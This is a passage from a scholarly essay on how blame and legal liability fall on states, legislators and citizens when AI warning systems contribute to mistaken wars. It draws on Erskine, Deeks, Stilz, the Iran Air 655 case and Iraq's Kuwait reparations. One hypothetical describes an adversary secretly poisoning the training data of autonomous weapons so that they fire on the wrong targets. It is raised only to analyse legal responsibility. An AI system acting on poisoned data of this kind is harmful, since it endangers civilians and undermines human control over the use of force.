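The agency has a weaker excuse. It kept records of all ten cuts, and it could have appointed someone to look at them together. An individualist can sometimes identify who should have made that appointment, but the search may lead back through retired officials to people who designed the agency before anyone had thought of AI warning systems. If none of them was careless and the organisation still failed to do something it could easily have done, blaming the state assigns responsibility for a failure that no individual can be blamed for.

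If instead the procedures are good and an enemy deceives the government with an undetectable forgery, the state has the same excuse as its ministers. It still has to explain itself to the neighbour and may owe compensation, but calling it blameworthy would hide the fact that nobody is to blame.

So Oimann's claim that a group remains responsible when its members do not is right about the shortened checks but too optimistic about the forgery. To tell such cases apart, a critic should say what the state ought to have done differently. She has something to blame the state for if she can name a procedure that it lacked and could have had, but not if she can only say that the war was terrible.

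### How AI could make a state worse at learning

Erskine thinks organisations can learn. A state does so when it looks back on what it did, judges it against its own aims or other people's expectations, and changes its rules or habits in ways that outlast the people involved. She and the sociologist Jenny Davis give Britain's response to the Iraq war as an example. After the Chilcot inquiry, officials reviewed how the national security departments share information, take decisions and revise a strategy that is failing. Erskine and Davis do not claim that these reforms were ideal or will prevent another such war.

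They worry that AI could damage this ability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state can take international norms of restraint to heart, and respond to criticism for breaking them, only if it can learn.
2. To learn, it must be able to work out how it reached a decision and then change how it decides.
3. Governments will build AI into many stages of their decisions about war, from the analysts' first assessments to the papers that ministers read.
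4. This will make it harder for a state to reconstruct its decisions and to change.
5. So the state will respond less to criticism, and will be more likely to go to war when it should not.

Erskine and Davis give four grounds for the fourth step. New systems reroute information and break up chains of command, so the reviews attached to the old arrangements may disappear, at least for a time. Machine-learning systems are also opaque, so an inquiry might establish that an alert swayed the cabinet but be unable to find out what produced it.

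Deference to machines can also become part of an organisation's routine, which Erskine and Davis call institutional automation bias. In a weak form, many individuals defer at successive stages and the effects add up. In a strong form, the procedures remove the checks, as in the example of the ten hours that shrink to one. Finally, Erskine and Davis expect these systems to make organisations even more resistant to change, because a model trained on old cases will not readily recognise a new situation or suggest a response that nobody has tried.

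Erskine and Davis describe their argument as a provocation for later research. It is a conjecture, and nobody has yet measured the effect they predict.

A government does not always need to understand how an AI system works internally to learn from its failure. If an alert was false, officials can decide never again to act on an alert without independent evidence, whatever caused the error. Investigators may even have an advantage over those who study human decisions, which cannot be rerun. If officials have kept the exact version of the system and its inputs, investigators can run it again with one report removed and see whether the alert disappears.

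The objection that AI models rely on old data is also less convincing than it was, since engineers can retrain a model in weeks, while a ministry may keep a doctrine for decades. Officials can also rely on outdated assumptions without using software, as the British agencies that were certain about Iraq's weapons did.

The conclusion also does not follow from the first step. A state may hold back from war because its leaders fear sanctions, or because voters have elected more cautious leaders, even if the institution itself has learned nothing. Erskine and Davis could reply that such restraint will not last, but that is a further claim about how states behave.

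The argument about routines is the most persuasive because it applies whether or not the software is opaque. Once an agency has abolished its checks, nobody is left in a position to notice that they are needed.

Wars are too rare for researchers to test this directly, so they would have to look at agencies that make many decisions and are regularly criticized, such as welfare, immigration and tax offices. They could compare how often offices that adopted AI and similar offices that did not repeated an error after a court or an auditor had condemned it. If the offices with AI repeated their errors more often than the others, and had not done so before adopting it, that would give Erskine and Davis some support.

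Robodebt, a civilian welfare scheme in Australia, unlawfully demanded money from recipients, using a calculation that spread their annual income evenly over the year. In 2023 a royal commission was able to explain exactly what had gone wrong, but the calculation was simple arithmetic. The failures of an opaque system would be harder to explain.

An experiment could resemble war more closely if teams of officials investigated the same mistaken strike in a simulated crisis and then rewrote the procedures. Half the teams would study a record in which an AI system had raised the alarm, and half a record in which human analysts had. A second simulated crisis would test which procedures worked better. However, this would measure learning over days, whereas Erskine and Davis predict a slow decline over years.

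### A state that can no longer examine its reasons

If Erskine and Davis are right, AI might threaten a state's moral agency as well as its good behaviour. By Erskine's criteria, a state is a moral agent partly because it can examine its own reasons. If it lost that ability altogether, nobody could justly blame it for what it did afterwards, any more than they could blame the alert system. A government could therefore put its state beyond blame by destroying that ability.

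A state that relies on AI is unlikely to lose its moral agency entirely. Erskine sets a low threshold for moral agency, and a state whose lawyers, auditors and legislators still argue about war can reflect on it even if one source of its information is opaque. The state could more easily lose the ability to reflect in one area. For example, it might still be able to reconsider its tax policy but be unable to explain why it had believed an attack was coming.

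A state that lost the ability to explain and revise its decisions about war would still be to blame if it had let that ability decay while it could still have noticed. States that use AI in these decisions therefore have a duty to preserve that ability. Leaders who removed checks or dismissed the people who understood them would also be responsible for their own conduct.

### Attribution and breach

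International law holds states responsible whether or not they are moral agents. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main rules in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it, meaning that the law counts it as the state's own, and that breaches one of the state's international obligations. These rules cannot settle the argument between individualists and their critics, because a legal system can assign liability to anything. They also do not depend on the outcome of that argument, so a state that had lost the ability to reflect would still be liable.

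When a cabinet orders a strike, the decision is easy to attribute to the state. Ministers, legislators, judges and soldiers are all organs of the state, and their official conduct counts as the state's even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Zigane points out in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that the same holds for armed forces that fight with the help of AI.

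State responsibility is less obvious when a machine launches the strike. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state is responsible only for human conduct that helped cause the breach. An operator who has two seconds to cancel an attack and no idea what the sensors have detected has hardly contributed. The officials who chose the system and set its limits have contributed a great deal, so their conduct links the state to the breach. Boutin applies the same reasoning to systems that only give advice, if its recipients cannot realistically assess it. She concludes that AI leaves no gap in state responsibility.

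Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches the same conclusion but denies that the law requires a causal link. In her view, an act is the state's simply because a legal rule makes it so. The distinction makes little difference today, because somebody always decides to use the system, but it could matter for a future weapon that rewrites its own rules. Pacholska suggests treating such a weapon as an agent of the state, so that the state would answer for it without anyone proving that a commander did wrong. Boutin resists a similar idea because it suggests that the machine has a standing of its own, though Pacholska does not mean that such a weapon would be a moral agent.

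Both write mainly about the conduct of war. The same rules of attribution apply to the decision to start a war, but the obligations differ. The relevant one is the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, with its exception for self-defence.

Under the 2001 rules, whether a state must have been careless or ill-intentioned depends on the obligation it broke. According to International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026), lawyers already judge uses of force more by their effects than by the state's intentions, and AI reinforces this because nobody can infer intent from an opaque system. That is plausible for automated self-defence, but when a cabinet decides, investigators can still look for intent by examining its minutes and questioning its members.

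A responsible state must end the wrongful conduct and make reparation. It may also have to give guarantees of non-repetition. This makes the worry about institutional learning a legal problem, because a government that cannot discover why its system raised a false alarm cannot credibly say it has repaired the system, though it can promise to switch it off. Other states may demand such guarantees even if they were not attacked, because every state owes all the others a duty not to commit aggression.

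### Iran Air 655

Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the UN Charter when it honestly but wrongly believes that it is under attack. A much-discussed modern example is Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter, although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified it correctly. The state's responsibility is the same whether a crew wrongly trusts a machine or wrongly overrules it, because the crew's conduct counts as the state's in both cases.

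The shooting took place during a naval clash, so it partly concerns the conduct of hostilities, but it also bears on the resort to force because the United States justified it as self-defence. The American government suggested that a mistake of fact might not make a state legally responsible, and several other governments, including those of Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree.

In 1988 a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after mistaking it for a military aircraft. Iran first sought a condemnation from the UN's civil aviation agency and then sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran United States Claims Tribunal* recounts. In August 1994 the two governments told the court that they were negotiating, and on 9 February 1996 they signed several agreements. In the one they submitted to the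 court, they described the US payment as a "full and final" settlement of their disputes over the incident. The judges therefore never decided whether the mistake excused the United States.

Only $61.8 million of the $131.8 million settlement was for the airliner, as an award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) confirms. The agreements also settled unrelated cases before that tribunal. Briscoe reported in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* that the families of Iranian victims would share the $61.8 million, and that the State Department said no American money would go to Iran's government.

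The United States had also considered paying other countries whose citizens had died. Justice Department lawyers concluded in *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989) that a standing federal fund could cover such settlements.

None of this amounts to a ruling that the United States broke the law. In July 1988 President Reagan had offered the families compensation ex gratia (as a humanitarian gesture, not a legal debt), and a government may settle a lawsuit without believing it would have lost. The payments do not show that the shooting was lawful either. Pacholska observes that states also pay ex gratia compensation for obvious violations, so the form of payment is weak evidence of whether an attack was legal. Although the case is good evidence that a state may end up paying for an honest mistake, it is poor evidence about whether the state must pay.

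### Honest mistakes in self-defence

On a strict reading of the UN Charter, a state may defend itself only "if an armed attack occurs", so a sincere but mistaken belief that one has occurred is not enough. In 2003 the International Court of Justice considered American attacks on Iranian oil platforms and found that the United States had not proved that Iran was behind the incidents that prompted them. The judges said that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is strict and objective, and that it leaves states no "measure of discretion". But they were not asked what would follow from a mistake that any careful government would have made.

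Supporters of the strict reading also cite a 1904 incident in which a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) interprets the international inquiry that followed as imposing absolute liability, because the inquiry found the firing unjustifiable without finding the Russian commander negligent. This precedent is weak because it is forty years older than the Charter, and "unjustifiable" could mean that the commander had no reasonable grounds to open fire.

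The contrary view is that a reasonable mistake is not a breach. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, would judge a state by the information it had when it acted. The law professor Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts a narrower exception, for honest and reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot reactions that leave no time to deliberate. That exception might protect a ship's captain, but it would not protect the cabinet in the false-warning case if the ministers had a day to discuss the alert. And if they knew that only 9 of every 59 alerts were correct, their belief in an attack would not be reasonable under any version of the test.

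The view that a reasonable mistake makes a strike lawful faces a further difficulty. A state has no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence, so the neighbour, which had never threatened the attacker, would have no right to fire back. It makes more sense to treat the mistake as an excuse. The strike is still wrongful, so the neighbour may defend itself, but the attacker deserves less condemnation than an aggressor. The 2001 rules already allow for something similar, since a state with a valid excuse may still have to compensate the victim.

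### Three wars started by error

Ashley Deeks applies these rules to automated self-defence. She tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, and she tests this standard on three invented scenarios. In each, State A has deployed a fleet of underwater vehicles that can fire missiles without further orders.

In the scenario with a flawed system, two of State B's warships pass lawfully through State A's waters. A's vehicles mistake this for an imminent attack and sink both ships. Deeks thinks A may have committed no wrong under the law on the resort to force if it trained and tested the vehicles as a reasonable state would. But she thinks A should have to prove this and may still owe compensation. She presumes the result would be the same if people had fired on an AI system's advice.

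In the scenario with a poisoned system, B secretly corrupts the data on which A trains its vehicles. The vehicles then mistake a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers for a warship from a third state, C, and fire at both the ship and one of C's naval centres. If B corrupted the data before A tested the vehicles, A is probably responsible, provided that reasonable security and testing would have revealed the problem. If B interfered afterwards, A might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to comply with the law. That plea fails if A accepted the risk, and Deeks notes that some lawyers would say A did so by relying on autonomous weapons at all. The case that B itself caused an unlawful use of force against C depends on whether B could have foreseen that the vehicles might launch missiles.

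In the scenario with competing systems, State A's vehicles use sonar to examine State B's vehicles just outside A's territorial waters. B's vehicles jam the sonar, A's vehicles treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and B's vehicles respond with missiles. Each state programmed its vehicles with a rule that might look defensible in isolation. Deeks thinks both states probably acted unreasonably, because they should have expected an encounter like this now that so many navies use such vehicles.

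She would also require a state, before deploying such a system, to demand very high confidence in its performance, have friendly hackers attack it, and test it against a rival AI system. If governments think these checks go beyond what is reasonable, she proposes that they adopt a stricter standard of "abundance of caution". She writes that the mistakes in her scenarios would very likely not have happened under either standard.

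That seems too optimistic about the flawed system. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle raises a false alarm in fewer than one of every 10,000 weeks, testers would have to watch it for about 30,000 weeks, or roughly 575 years, without a false alarm. A hundred vehicles could accumulate that many weeks in under six years. But they would all run the same software, so a situation that triggered a false alarm in one would probably trigger it in the rest, and the fleet would provide much less evidence than its total running time suggests. Trials against a rival system are more promising, because they test for a specific failure that designers can foresee.

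Under strict liability, a state would be liable for every mistaken strike, however careful it had been. This would avoid arguments about how much testing is enough. It would also spare the victim from investigating an opaque and secret system, though Deeks deals with much of that problem by placing the burden of proof on the state that fired. Contrary to a common objection, states would still gain from being careful, because making fewer mistakes would save money and lives. Boutin notes that strict liability for military AI would require new rules, which states have not adopted.

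### Duties before anyone switches the system on

Deeks's standard applies only after something has gone wrong. Boutin argues that a state can break international law much earlier, when it designs or buys a system, because a state can be responsible for breaching an obligation even if nobody has suffered harm. Under her approach, which she calls compliance by design, a state must build its legal obligations into a system from the start and test whether the system can meet them. If the system cannot, the state must stop the project or change it so that people make the decisions the system cannot make lawfully. A state that buys a system must seek information from the supplier and run its own tests, and it cannot excuse itself by choosing not to investigate.

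Most of the duties Boutin relies on come from the law on the conduct of war and from human rights law. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to ensure respect for humanitarian law, and a later protocol requires its members to review the legality of every new weapon, means or method of warfare. Boutin thinks this review extends beyond weapons to other military uses of AI. Applying the review requirement to software that a cabinet uses to judge whether an attack is coming would be a stretch, since such software is not a way of fighting.

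Human rights law offers a better basis for holding a state responsible. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee stated that a state whose aggression kills people violates their right to life. It added that a state may fail in its duty to protect life if it does not take all reasonable measures to settle its disputes peacefully. A lawyer could argue that testing a warning system is one of those measures. However, the committee's interpretations do not bind states, and it was not discussing software.

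The UN Charter forbids unlawful strikes but does not mention the preparations that make them likely. A government that installs an untested warning system and happens never to receive a false alarm has probably broken no rule on the use of force, even though it has risked the lives of people in a neighbouring country.

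## Citizens and legislatures

A state that owes compensation for a mistaken war must take most of the money from its people. Some of them supported the war, some protested against it, and some were too young to know about it. Whether they should pay is a separate question from whether they are to blame.

A citizen is to blame for a war only if she knowingly or carelessly helped bring it about and has no excuse. She may also have had a duty to try to prevent it, for instance by voting or protesting. She can be liable to repair the damage without being to blame, because liability means only that others can fairly make her bear part of the cost. In the false-warning case, a woman who protested outside parliament before the strike has done her duty and is not to blame, but the government may still tax her to rebuild the neighbour's towns.

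### Voters as authors of a war

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer borrows a principle from the philosopher J. Glenn Gray: the freer people are to influence what their community does, the guiltier they are when it does evil. Walzer imagines a small democracy whose citizens vote on whether to fight. Those who vote for an aggressive war are to blame for it, while those who don't bother to vote are to blame only for their indifference. Opponents may have to do more than vote if a protest could still stop the war.

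In a large modern state, most people have little influence on the decision to go to war and know mainly what the government tells them. Walzer therefore expects less of them, and more of the minority who understand what is happening and can make themselves heard. A newspaper editor who suspects the alert is false has a stronger duty to speak than a night-shift worker with the same suspicion.

Eric Beerbohm demands more of citizens. His book *In Our Name* (2012) treats complicity in injustice as an occupational hazard of democratic citizenship. He regards voters as co-authors of what their government does, so a voter cannot disown its actions on the grounds that her vote made no difference. Abstaining does not remove the risk of complicity, and that risk gives citizens more reason to take part. He proposes a division of labour in which citizens supply moral principles and legislators apply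 them to particular policies. In the false-warning case, citizens might hold that their country should strike first only on strong evidence, and legislators would then have to find out whether an alert meets that standard.

The comparison with authorship works best when a party has campaigned for a war, or when voters re-elect a government that has already started one. It works less well in the false-warning case. Someone who voted for the government two years earlier because of its hospital policy had no part in the decision to strike, and most supporters of the strike learned of it when it was over. Their support may be callous or gullible, but it did not cause the strike unless ministers were counting on it.

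### Paying without being to blame

Anna Stilz thinks citizens can owe part of the cost of their state's wrongs without being to blame for them. She argues that people cannot secure their rights alone, so they need a state to define and enforce those rights, and a state that does this properly acts with their authority even when they disagree with it. According to Jubb's *Participation in and Responsibility for State Injustices* (2014), Stilz requires the state to give citizens basic liberties, equal status, guaranteed subsistence and a democratic share in making the law. To show that this authority has limits, she compares the state to a guardian, who may make decisions for a child but may not gamble away the child's inheritance.

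*Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) argues that Stilz's theory can cover only acts that are unjustified but excusable. It denies that the 2003 invasion of Iraq was such an act, and doubts that any other case in recorded history was. AI advice could create one. If an undetectable forgery misled a careful cabinet, the war would be wrong but excusable, and citizens would owe their share of the compensation. If the ministers never asked how often the AI system's alerts were false, the war would be inexcusable, and Stilz's argument would no longer show that citizens owed anything. On this reading, the worse a government had behaved, the weaker the attacked country's claim on its taxpayers would be. That is hard to accept, because the attacked country needs the money just as much.

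In *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, Steinhoff argues that Stilz's argument is redundant on her own premises unless the state lets citizens decide whether to compensate the victims. When a legitimate state raises a tax to pay compensation, citizens already have a duty to pay it. But that duty does not determine whom the state ought to tax, or whether it is fair for other countries to demand money that will come from taxpayers.

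*Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* (Pasternak 2021) bases citizens' liability on what they do together. People act together when they intend to do their part in a shared activity, and they then share responsibility for putting right the wrongs that result. Most citizens of a democracy support their state's general ability to make and carry out decisions by paying taxes, obeying laws and voting, so they participate in its policies, including those they dislike. They are not exempt just because they did not choose their citizenship, since people also accept obligations to families they did not choose. A citizen is exempt, however, if she has good reason to regard her membership as forced on her.

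This theory makes liability depend partly on an attitude. Jubb objects that people can intentionally do things they resent, and that they have little control over what they resent. The theory is also hard to apply, because no tax office can check how someone felt about her citizenship on the day of the strike, and after a disastrous war many people would report having felt alienated. A government could tax everyone as an approximation, but it would then charge some people who owe nothing.

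Jubb prefers to ask whether a regime relies on its people's acceptance and whether they could have known about the wrong. North Korea let up to a tenth of its population starve in the 1990s and kept control by force, so by this test its people in general owe nothing for its crimes. Nazi Germany, though not a democracy, relied on broad popular support for most of its existence. Jubb thinks its citizens were liable for much the same reason as white Americans under racial segregation. Stilz treats these two groups differently because she counts the United States of that period as a democratic state for its white citizens.

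In *Not in Their Name* (2019), Holly Lawford-Smith denies that ordinary citizens are culpable for what their state does. On her account, the state consists of the government and the people it employs. A moral agent needs a way of reaching coherent decisions, and she doubts that millions of citizens could be part of such an agent. They may share a vague commitment to the rule of law, but not to a particular strike. She holds that state employees share culpability in proportion to their role and influence, so the intelligence chief would have a large share and a postal clerk a tiny one.

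The clerk is an awkward case for Lawford-Smith because he has no more say over a war than a taxpayer does, and both help to keep the state running. She answers that the clerk chose his job, whereas most people cannot choose whether to live under a state. This is a good reason not to blame the taxpayer, but it makes the clerk's share of blame seem like a technicality.

The table shows what these theories imply for four people, none of whom works for the state. The first three live in the democracy of the false-warning case. The fourth lives under a dictatorship that rules by force and made the same mistaken strike.

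| Theory | Supporter of the war | Opponent | Abstainer | Subject of the dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walzer | To blame if she helped to bring it about; pays | Not to blame if she did what she could; pays | To blame for indifference; pays | Rarely to blame; pays |
| Beerbohm | Complicit | Not complicit if she did enough to contest it | May be complicit | Not an author of the war |
| Stilz | Owes a share | Owes a share | Owes a share | Owes nothing on this ground |
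| Pasternak | Owes a share | Owes a share unless she has reason to see her citizenship as forced on her | The same as the opponent | Owes nothing |
| Lawford-Smith | Not culpable | Not culpable | Not culpable | Not culpable |

Some of these verdicts are compatible because they concern different questions. A citizen can be free of blame, as Lawford-Smith argues, and still owe a share of the cost, as Stilz argues. Walzer similarly calls citizenship a "common destiny" in which even a war's opponents pay through their taxes, but adds that distributing the costs is not distributing the guilt.

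### What Iraqis paid for the invasion of Kuwait

The compensation Iraq owed for invading Kuwait in August 1990 is a clear modern example of a population paying for its government's war. After a coalition expelled the Iraqi army in 1991, the UN Security Council affirmed that Iraq was liable for any direct loss, damage or injury that the invasion had caused to foreign governments, companies and individuals. It created the United Nations Compensation Commission to decide the claims, and a fund that received a share of Iraq's oil revenue. *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022) accompanies the final report on the scheme.

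Claimants asked for $352 billion, and the commission awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million of them. Iraq had roughly 18 million people at the time of the invasion, so the awards came to about $2,900 per person. Most Iraqis alive when Iraq made the last payment, in January 2022, were born after the invasion. That payment came more than 31 years after Saddam Hussein ordered the invasion and almost 19 years after he lost power.

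The Security Council set Iraq's contribution at 30 per cent of its oil export revenue. It lowered the share to 25 per cent in 2000 to help meet Iraqis' humanitarian needs, and to 5 per cent in 2003. The commission suspended the payments at the end of 2014, when Iraq was fighting the Islamic State group. They resumed in 2018 at 0.5 per cent and rose to 3 per cent in 2020.

The payments could hurt ordinary people without appearing on anyone's tax bill. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, distinguishes costs that are part of carrying out a state's duty from costs that are side effects of doing so. A special tax would be part of carrying out the duty. If a clinic never opens because the oil money has gone abroad, that is a side effect, and it does the most harm to the people who depend most on the state.

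Companies, governments and international organisations received almost 78 per cent of the money, although individuals made up 99.7 per cent of successful claimants. In the UN Compensation Commission's table of awards, the 67 successful oil-sector claims brought in $21.5 billion, while the 3,935 successful claims for serious injury or the death of a close relative brought in $13.4 million. The commission paid a fixed $2,500 for each injury or death in that category, up to $10,000 for a family, though people with larger losses could claim more in another category. According to the commission's *Summary of Awards*, 78 per cent of the compensation went to Kuwait, one of the world's richest countries for its size.

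Walzer could accept that Iraqis had to pay, since on his view they shared a common fate and paying did not imply guilt. Stilz's theory gives no ground for charging them in 1991, because Saddam's state protected almost none of the rights a state must protect to act with its citizens' authority. Pasternak discusses the case directly and also finds no ground for charging them. Many Iraqis served in the army, attended rallies or informed on dissidents, but the regime's propaganda and repression gave them little chance to reflect on their citizenship. She thinks the international community should instead pursue the people who were to blame. Lawford-Smith would blame Saddam's officials and employees, but her theory leaves open who should pay if their assets are not enough.

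Jubb's test would require evidence of how far Saddam's rule rested on acceptance, which probably varied by region. In the Kurdish north, his forces had killed tens of thousands of people two years before the invasion of Kuwait, and the deductions from Iraq's oil revenue also hurt Kurds.

The timing of Iraq's payments complicates these verdicts. The phases Gaffey describes add up to a little over $17 billion before the Security Council cut the rate in 2003. Iraq therefore paid about two-thirds of the money after the dictatorship had fallen, mostly under governments that Iraqis had elected. Pasternak also thinks that citizens of today's democracies can share responsibility for repairing the lingering harms of the past. Her theory might therefore support some of the later payments, provided that Iraqis willingly took part in the new state, though it is still odd for a people to become responsible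 for a dictator's debts only after removing him.

Refusing to charge the Iraqis would have left the losses with other innocent people, such as foreign workers who fled Kuwait with nothing. The first payments to individuals, of up to $2,500, are therefore the easiest to defend, and the commission was right to give them priority. Successful individuals received about $11.7 billion in total. None of these theories adequately justifies the other $40.7 billion, because much of it moved money from a poor population to companies and governments that could more easily have borne the loss.

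In the false-warning case the attacker is a democracy, so Stilz and Pasternak would let it pay the neighbour's claim out of taxes. The government could make the burden fairer by taxing the rich more heavily and recovering what it can from anyone at fault. But liability for tax depends more on residence than on citizenship. A foreign nurse who arrived last year would help to pay, while a citizen who voted for the government and then emigrated might not. Jubb notes that the argument from taking part in a political order strictly applies to legal residents, though most writers on the subject refer to citizens.

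### When citizens cannot see the reason

Citizens can argue about a war only if they know why their government wants to fight it. In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) describes how AI compounds the secrecy of national security decisions, because officials who use an opaque AI system may themselves be unable to explain its output. In a Just Security article of the same title, based on the book, Deeks asks how the public can then trust both the systems and the people who rely on them.

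Secrecy and the difficulty of explaining a system's alerts each make the other harder to overcome. A government can end secrecy by publishing a file, but if the file records only that a system raised an alert, readers still won't know what the neighbouring state did to cause it. Outside engineers might find the fault by testing the system, but secrecy denies them access to it.

Suppose the prime minister announces on television that an attack is imminent. If the cabinet repeats every alert it receives, the announcement is no better evidence than the alert. When the neighbour prepares an attack in 1 per cent of periods, the chance that the announcement is true is still about 15 per cent, however sure the prime minister sounds. Of 59 alerts, 9 would be true and 50 false. If the cabinet's checks caught four-fifths of the false alerts and rejected none of the true ones, 9 true and 10 false alerts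 would remain, and the chance would rise to 9 in 19, or 47 per cent. Viewers cannot tell these situations apart unless they know how the cabinet checks its alerts.

This ignorance gives most citizens a good excuse for believing the announcement. It is a weaker excuse for demanding a strike, because someone who cannot check a reason for killing people can at least wait to hear more. If a government refuses even to disclose whether its evidence came from an AI system, citizens have grounds to doubt the claim.

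The theories differ on whether secrecy reduces citizens' liability. For Stilz and Pasternak, citizens can be liable without knowing why their state acted, so hiding the alert would not reduce anyone's share of the cost. Jubb thinks citizens are not responsible for secret wrongs. His example is Westminster City Council in London, whose leader in the 1980s secretly moved poorer tenants out of marginal wards to win elections. Voters could not have acquiesced in a scheme she had hidden from them, and the courts held her and her associates personally liable for some of the costs.

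In the false-warning strike, everyone knows that the country has gone to war, but few know that the evidence was an unchecked alert. By Jubb's reasoning, citizens who keep supporting the campaign are involved in the war, but not in the officials' secret decision to install an untested system. If that decision were the only wrong, they might owe nothing. But the war was wrong too, so the secrecy would not free them of all responsibility.

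Citizens can also ask for rules before any crisis, such as a ban on striking in response to an AI alert without independent evidence. They may never see a particular alert, but they can know that their government is bringing AI into its intelligence work, because agencies have announced this publicly. Like Holly Smith's doctor, who left his journal unread, citizens who ignore every public warning about AI systems are not fully excused by their ignorance when one of those systems misleads the cabinet.

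Taken literally, this duty would demand far too much of ordinary people, who would also have to study bank regulation, vaccine safety and the water supply, since government neglect of any of these can kill. Walzer's principle is more reasonable. It implies that engineers who understand error rates, journalists who cover defence and party members who write manifestos should press for rules, because they have the knowledge or influence to do so. Others do enough if they take the subject seriously when someone raises it with them and don't punish politicians who ask awkward questions about an alert.

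Just Security describes a less direct route, in which people say what they think of AI products that are not secret, and so influence what companies such as Google and OpenAI build and what security agencies can buy from them. This pressure is real but weak, since a customer's opinion of a chatbot has little bearing on how far a cabinet should trust a warning system.

### Legislators who approve a war

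Legislators have less excuse than voters because they hold powers that voters lack. Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments abroad. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, although presidents often use force without seeking its approval. A British government has no legal duty to seek a vote, but when David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action in Syria in 2013, it refused. Legislators can also withhold money, question ministers and, in many countries, demand documents. They can be culpable even on Lawford-Smith's theory, because they belong to the state.

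The Gulf of Tonkin vote in the United States resembles the false-warning case. In August 1964 the Johnson administration told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers in the gulf for the second time in three days. Three days later the House of Representatives voted 416–0, and the Senate 88–2, to authorise force in Southeast Asia. The second attack almost certainly never happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later found that intelligence officers had misread intercepted messages and left out most of the evidence against an attack. Wayne Morse, one of the two senators who voted no, had wanted proper hearings first.

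Members of Congress could not have found the mistranslations themselves, so they had some excuse for believing the attack had happened. They had less excuse for giving the president such broad authority in three days, when the destroyers were safe and no one was about to invade the United States. In the false-warning case, a legislator who approves the strike might have only an hour to decide, but she can still ask ministers the questions they should have asked about the alert. If they lie to her, most of the blame is theirs, but if she does not ask, she shares it. Many US senators share blame for the same reason, because they voted on Iraq in 2002 without reading the full classified intelligence assessment.

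Access to secrets does not always enable legislators to judge them. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Secrecy rules prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. A legislator briefed on an AI warning system under the same rules would have no means of judging it. She could fairly refuse to approve its use until she was allowed to consult an expert.

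Just Security attributes the weakness of congressional oversight to thin staffing, limited expertise and politics, and adds that US courts largely defer to the president on national security. Carnegie Mellon University's account of a 2026 lecture by Deeks describes scrutiny by Congress and the courts as reactive and partial at best. Reactive scrutiny comes too late to prevent a mistaken war. US law requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, but in the false-warning case the missiles would have landed by then.

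Recent scrutiny has dealt mostly with weapons. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing concerned targeting during a war, not the decision to start one, but a cabinet with ten minutes to assess an alert has a similar problem. In a defence law of December 2024, Congress required yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the armed forces approve and deploy. A year earlier, a British House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems insisted in *Proceed with Caution* that the government must not use secrecy to avoid accountability. A legislature could apply the same methods to software that advises on whether to go to war, but a report on weapons would not cover it.

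Deeks proposes that Congress pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action statute, which requires the president to approve each operation in a written finding and notify the intelligence committees. If Congress cannot agree on that, she would have it at least require reports on how the government uses such systems. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with a permanent expert staff, which would have addressed Rockefeller's complaint. A framework statute could require ministers to disclose an AI warning system's error rates before relying on it, and to confirm in writing that independent evidence supports an alert before acting on it.

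Such a statute would give legislators a clearer duty. They would have had months in peacetime to question the people who built and tested the system before approving the conditions for its use, so a lack of time in a crisis would no longer excuse them for not knowing the system's error rates. A backbencher who was not allowed to see the rates could still demand that someone she trusted see them.

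Legislators may also learn from foreign allies. Deeks expects allies to know something about the AI tools the US military develops or uses, and to have leverage when the United States wants their cooperation. If an ally refuses to join a strike until it has seen the evidence, it could expose a weakness in the alert that the attacking state's own legislature had no chance to find.

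## International organisations and coalitions

Allies often make decisions about war through an organisation, and in the false-warning case an alliance supported the strike. If the alliance is only a forum for governments, its support was the sum of their separate decisions, and those governments should answer for it. If the alliance can deliberate and act as a body, it may also have failed in its own duties.

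### Whether an organisation is more than its members

International organisations have the most trouble meeting two of Erskine's criteria for institutional moral agency: the ability to overrule their members and the ability to carry out their own decisions.

The UN Security Council can sometimes overrule its members. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. In March 2011 ten members voted to authorise force in Libya and five, including China, Russia and Germany, abstained, but a single veto would have stopped the resolution. In *Blood on the UN's hands* (2004), Erskine calls the UN a moral agent only "with great care, and some qualification". In *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Possibility of Institutional Learning* (2020), she calls it a "transient" one, because a veto in effect replaces majority voting with a requirement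 of unanimity and leaves the UN unable to decide as a body.

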